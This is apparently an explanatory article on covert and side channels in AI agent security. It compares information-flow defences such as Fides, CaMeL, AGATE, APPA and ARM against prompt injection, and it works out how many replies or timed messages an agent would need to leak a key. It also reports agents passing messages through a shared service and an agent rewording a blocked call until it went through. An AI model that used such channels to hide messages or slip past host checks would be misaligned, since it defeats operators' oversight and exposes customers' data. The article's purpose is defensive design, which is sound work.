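A side channel can remain even when nothing bypasses the host. A missed tool path, by contrast, lets an ordinary output bypass the host. This happened when the inbox agent's script contacted the payment provider directly, and the shop could fix it by blocking the connection.

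| Side channel | Example in the shop | Why a check on each call misses it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data inside an allowed call | An agent copies a customer's complaint into a permitted email to the courier | The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the host has no record of where the text came from | Labels that follow the data |
| The pattern or timing of calls and refusals | The choice among eight replies | Each call is harmless, and only the series carries the secret | Fewer choices, call budgets, fixed release times, uniform refusals |
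| A service that several agents use | One agent renames a draft and another lists the drafts | Each agent makes a permitted call, and the host checks the two calls separately | Separate storage for each agent |
| A file that another program acts on later | An agent saves a spreadsheet that the accounting program imports overnight | The write is permitted, and the effect comes after the check | Holding the file for approval, or confining the program that reads it |

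### Labels that follow the data

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a secret inside an allowed call. A maintenance document tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is a credential, and the operator has assumed that its name is accurate. The researchers ran this scenario in two agent programs with made-up data and no defence, and both agents put the value into the public record.

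To catch this, the host has to track where data came from. Information-flow control labels data and checks the labels before anything leaves. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, apply it to agents. Both keep untrusted data away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, derives the task's steps and permitted data flows from the user's request. According to *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), material the agent reads later can't change those steps, and further restrictions limit where data may go. When Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, it stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended one.

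Fides is a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe in detail. Each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

```
readers(x with y)  =  readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
x with y is trusted  ⇔  x is trusted and y is trusted
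```

If the owner and the courier may read an order, and the owner and the customer may read an email, then only the owner may read a text based on both. Before a call runs, Fides can apply two rules:

```
send text to recipients     →  every recipient ∈ readers(text)
take a consequential action →  the call and its arguments are trusted
```

A model can reword a secret until no phrase of the original remains, so Fides gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in the model's context, rather than comparing wording. This is safe but strict. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, its whole conversation is untrusted, and the second rule blocks every consequential action.

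Fides avoids some of this by letting the agent pass on values that it can't read. If a tool result would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the result and shows the planner only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planner can use that name as an argument, and Fides inserts the stored text when the call runs. An agent can forward three emails in this way without reading them. (Liu's Handle-Capability Protocol uses handles and sealed reads for a similar purpose.)

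Sometimes an agent's next step depends on untrusted content, as when a user wants a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. Fides can then give the email to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Fides ranks answer formats by how much information they can carry, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer based on an untrusted email but reject free text.

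### What labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaging over five runs. They paired each user task with the attacks for the same group of applications. The table shows the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four groups.

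| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 41.9% |
| Agent that can never read stored values, no rules | 0 | 46.5% |
| Fides without its rules | 21 | 60.6% |
| Fides with its rules | 0 | 50.0% |

The rules stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks an ordinary agent completed. Fides recovered about eight percentage points of that loss. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, Fides's advantage over the ordinary agent with rules rose to 16 points, largely because o1 was better at using stored values.

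Many of the remaining failures were intended. Some banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an attack works. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes this as a structural tension, because an agent with an open-ended task often can't choose its next step until it has read something from outside.

AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels in this test were therefore unusually well placed, since a real operator has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

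The attacks are also dated. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) report in *APPA* that current frontier models resist AgentDojo's planted instructions without any defence. Liu's results only partly agree, since deepseek-v4-pro still carried out four of the attacker's goals. For the newest models, the Fides figures are therefore more useful for measuring lost tasks than prevented attacks.

In a newer comparison, Kravchenko and colleagues tested their own system, APPA, against two configurations they built from the Fides features in Microsoft's agent framework, using three models from 2026. One benchmark, AgentThreatBench, has 24 tasks based on a public list of threats to agents. No attack got past APPA. With ordinary prompts, at most 3.3 per cent of attacks got past the Fides configurations. With prompts that encouraged the model to follow instructions in the material it read, between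 5.0 and 30.8 per cent did.

In one of the two configurations, the policy did not check what passed from the agent's stored memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded. The person who wrote the policy had assumed that no check was needed there. A label protects data only where a rule checks it, so the fix is to check labels on this path too.

The gap was wider on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves. The Fides configurations completed 36 to 46 per cent of the tasks and let 26 to 35 per cent of attacks through, while APPA completed 87 to 91 per cent and let none through. The researchers acknowledge that their Fides policies didn't express several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as limits on exact recipients. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well Fides could do if configured differently.

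APPA completes more tasks partly because it reads untrusted material in a disposable copy of the conversation. The copy returns a value in a form fixed beforehand, such as one entry from a short list, and APPA then discards the copy, so the main conversation stays trusted. Without these copies, one model's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88 to 56.5 per cent. Kravchenko and colleagues caution that a misled copy can still return a false entry, and that even a short list is a channel that can carry a small amount of information.

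### AGATE: comparing content

AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the text an agent reads, along with their source. When a call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with these fingerprints and refuses the call if the policy does not allow data from that source to go to that destination. No language model takes part in the decision.

Comparing text avoids treating a whole conversation as untrusted, but it can block ordinary work, much of which consists of copying. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and AGATE refused eight calls across six of them. Five refusals stopped a legitimate reuse of content, two resulted from false matches on file names, and one applied the policy correctly. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, and an agent can sometimes finish a task another way.

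Rewording can also defeat the comparison. In one mailbox-cleaning scenario, AGATE blocked a deletion, the agent changed the arguments, and the second call went through. The tool was a stand-in, so no mail was lost. The policy worked only if a forbidden request still resembled its source. A Fides-style label would have survived the rewording, but using one would also have blocked more of the agent's other work.

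AGATE could probably have matched the credential in the maintenance scenario, since the agent copied it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe how the check should work, but they ran the scenario only without AGATE, so they did not test it there.

### How much eight replies can carry

Costa and colleagues prove that Fides can prevent direct copying of secret data into public outputs. Their proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order of calls, their timing or the length of network messages. The eight standard replies could also leak information in a way the proof doesn't cover. Their text is public and contains no secret, so a check of the text's labels alone would pass all eight.

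The amount that can leak this way has an upper limit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so for a 128-bit key:

```
log₂ 8 = 3 bits per reply
128 ÷ 3 = 42.7, so 43 replies are enough
```

Suppose the host allows at most 20 replies a day. The table shows how long the agent would take to leak different secrets if it used every reply for this purpose and the outsider received all of them.

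| Secret | Size | Replies needed | Time at 20 replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a certain customer has written in | 1 bit | 1 | Immediate |
| A six-digit login code | 20 bits | 7 | Less than a day |
| A 128-bit key | 128 bits | 43 | 3 days |
| A one-megabyte customer list | 8,000,000 bits | 2,666,667 | About 365 years |

The rate limit protects the customer list for practical purposes, but it only delays the loss of the key. The delay is useful if the owner replaces the key before all of it leaks. If the owner does this every day, at most 60 bits of any one key can leak, and an attacker would have to guess the other 68.

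For the login code, the spacing of the replies matters more than the daily total. If the agent can send its 20 daily replies at any time, it can send seven within a few minutes, while the code is still valid. If the host releases one reply an hour, the seventh arrives at least six hours after the first, when the code has probably expired. Rate limits can't protect a fact that fits into a single reply.

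Common size limits have the same weakness. The Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a checking layer that Chinaei built for tool-using agents, rejects text arguments over 10,000 characters, optional text fields over 50 characters, and calls to any tool after the first 100 in a session. These limits make it hard to export a database, but a 128-bit key is only 32 characters in hexadecimal, so it fits in one optional field. Even if a tool accepted only a choice among eight options, 100 calls would carry 300 bits, enough for two such keys.

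A budget also has to cover everything that can write to the same destination. If ten sessions of the inbox agent each had its own budget of 20 replies, the key could leak in about five hours at an even pace instead of three days.

### Timing

A timing channel carries information by when something happens rather than what, as Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, puts it. If the inbox agent can choose the minute within each hour at which a reply goes out, the outsider can read the minute as well as the text:

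```
8 replies × 60 minutes = 480 combinations
log₂ 480 ≈ 8.9 bits per reply
128 ÷ 8.9 = 14.4, so 15 replies are enough
```

The host already holds every output, so it can remove this part of the channel by releasing all replies on the hour, in the order the emails arrived. Each reply then carries three bits again, or slightly more because sending no reply is a ninth option. Customers wait up to an hour for an acknowledgement, which few would mind, but the same delay would be unacceptable for a tool the agent uses hundreds of times an hour.

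Lampson called the full version of this defence masking. The customer determines everything the confined program puts into a legitimate or covert channel, and the system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations. For the shop, a fixed rule would choose the reply. This would eliminate the leak, but the agent would have no part in answering customers.

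### What a refusal discloses

Refusals give the agent information. In Chinaei's example, an agent tries to read an employee's salary record and the host refuses. The agent gets no data, but if the refusal is "permission denied" rather than "no such record", it can infer that the record exists and mention this in a permitted email. Labels on successful reads don't catch this leak, because the email contains nothing from the record. The designer of the check assumed that a refused call leaks nothing.

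A uniform refusal keeps the agent from learning whether a record is missing or forbidden. The host returns the same words after the same delay in both cases, and writes the true reason in a log that only the owner can read. The agent still learns that its request failed, which reveals up to one bit per attempt, so the host should also limit failed attempts. However, an honest agent can't tell a mistyped order number from a missing permission, and may give up on a task that one correction would have saved. Chinaei explains why detailed refusals leak information but does not test uniform ones, so it is unknown how many tasks would be lost this way.

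ARM instead includes refused actions in its provenance graph, a network that links each tool call to the data it used and returned. Every piece of data has one of five trust levels, and a call counts as no more trustworthy than the least trusted data anywhere in its history. The graph can also treat the fields of a record separately, so a contact's name may be trusted while the email address, which an outsider supplied, is not.

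When ARM refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call. ARM can't observe whether the refusal influenced the next call, so it treats that call as influenced and blocks it too.

Chinaei tested ARM on three scenarios written for the purpose: an email that revealed what a refusal had implied, a payment instruction that came from an untrusted email and passed through a formatting tool before going out, and an outsider's address in an otherwise trusted contact record. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler check, which tested only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

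This is a demonstration more than an evaluation, since each scenario was built to require one feature of the graph, and Chinaei gives no figures for harmless tasks. Those figures matter because an honest agent often responds to a refusal by correcting its call, and ARM would block the correction. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then count that block as another refusal and stop the next call as well. A host could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to calls that send something outside. The link also covers only the next call, so ARM can miss an influence that appears later.

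### Services that agents share

Two agents can communicate through anything that one can change and the other can observe. A Multics Technical Bulletin, written for an early time-sharing system, calls this a storage covert channel. Its classic case is a table shared by every program on the machine. When one program fills the table and another finds it full, a bit passes between them, regardless of what either is authorized to read. Lampson showed that file locks are enough, because programs that can tell whether a file is in use can send a continuous stream of bits through three files.

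Checking each call separately misses a side channel between two agents because both agents stay within their permissions and neither call contains a message on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left each other messages in a package service that all of them were allowed to use.

The most reliable defence is to give each agent its own copy of the service, or at least an account whose contents and status the others can't observe. Lampson's remedy for the file locks works the same way. The confined program reads a private copy, so a program that wants to change the original can't detect the reading. According to Purdue University lecture slides on Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, closing storage channels has little effect on a system's efficiency. Finding every shared object is the hard part, though Lipner considered it possible.

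Some agents have to share a service to work together. Fides labels what a tool stores as well as what it returns, so an agent that reads another's data also takes on that data's restrictions. The labels cover the contents of a shared store but not facts such as whether a name is taken or the store is full.

The shop's two agents share notes on purpose. The host could limit each note to an existing order number and one of four request types. A note would then carry two bits plus whatever the choice of order conveys, whereas free text could carry an entire email. The payments agent would no longer see details such as "the parcel arrived wet", and the owner would have to read the original email to find them.

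### Files that another program acts on later

An agent can save a file that is harmless until another program uses it. In the shop, the accounting program might import every spreadsheet in one folder overnight and pay the amounts listed. If an agent is allowed to write to that folder, it can cause a payment without calling a payment tool. The host checks the write, finds an ordinary file in a permitted place, and releases it. The accounting program runs outside the sandbox with the owner's authority, and its developer assumed that only the owner would put files there.

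Labels and content checks are both hard to apply here because the effect occurs after the agent's call, in a program the host doesn't control. When Zhang and colleagues compared their records with those of an OpenClaw installation, they found that theirs had no match for an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished.

Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted not to leak or is itself confined. For files, the host must therefore either run the second program under the agent's restrictions or hold the file until someone approves it, as Kairos does by staging file writes in a separate layer. The first option suits a script that sorts notes but not an accounting program that has to make payments.

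AGATE holds changes to one kind of file, the agent's memory files, because they affect later sessions. It saves any change to a protected memory file as a draft, which takes effect only when the operator approves it. This covers changes made with the ordinary tools for writing and editing files, but changes made through a command line need a separate check. AGATE also records which files an agent has written so that it can connect a later command with a file from earlier in the task.

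Approval takes the owner's time, and a person who sees only a file name will probably approve everything. The approval screen should therefore show what the other program will do with the file, such as "pay $180 to this account". For the accounting folder, a simpler fix is to remove the agent's write permission.

### Whether a slow leak is acceptable

Some leakage is probably unavoidable. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to the Purdue slides, Lipner concluded that closing covert channels carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". Costa and colleagues similarly conclude that a guarantee that also covered indirect leaks would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible once it had read a secret. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert channels from their claims, and Airlock, which gives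 the supervisor its own protected machine, also leaves some covert channels open.

The practical alternative is to limit the rate. Lampson already suggested this as the cheaper course for a customer who could accept some leakage. It works well for most business data, which is bulky, and the host can enforce it with a counter. Its weakness is small secrets. As the arithmetic shows, a limit low enough to protect a key for a year would leave the inbox agent almost unable to answer anyone:

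```
43 replies ÷ 365 days ≈ one reply every 8.5 days
```

A rate limit is therefore enough for large or short-lived data, but not for small secrets that stay valid. Such secrets should never enter the agent's context. The host can attach keys to requests it has already allowed, and the agent can pass on other secrets as stored values that it can't read. An agent can't encode a secret it has never read, although it may still reveal that the secret exists or when it uses the secret.

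How much effort the subtler channels deserve depends on what kind of agent the operator is worried about. A confused agent may well paste a credential into the wrong field, but it has no reason to encode one in a series of standard replies. An agent would do that only if it were cooperating with the person reading the replies, either because planted text had given it the code or because it was working against its operator. Lampson had the second case in mind, since the owner of his service had also written it. Most operators should deal first with secrets inside allowed calls and with files that other programs act on, because ordinary mistakes can cause harm through both.

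In the shop, the owner can have login codes and passwords sent to a mailbox that the inbox agent can't read. The host can release replies on the hour and limit the total across all addresses, because one person can write from many addresses. Someone could still find out whether a particular customer had complained that week, since the answer fits into one reply. If the owner considers that too much of a leak, she has to choose the replies herself.
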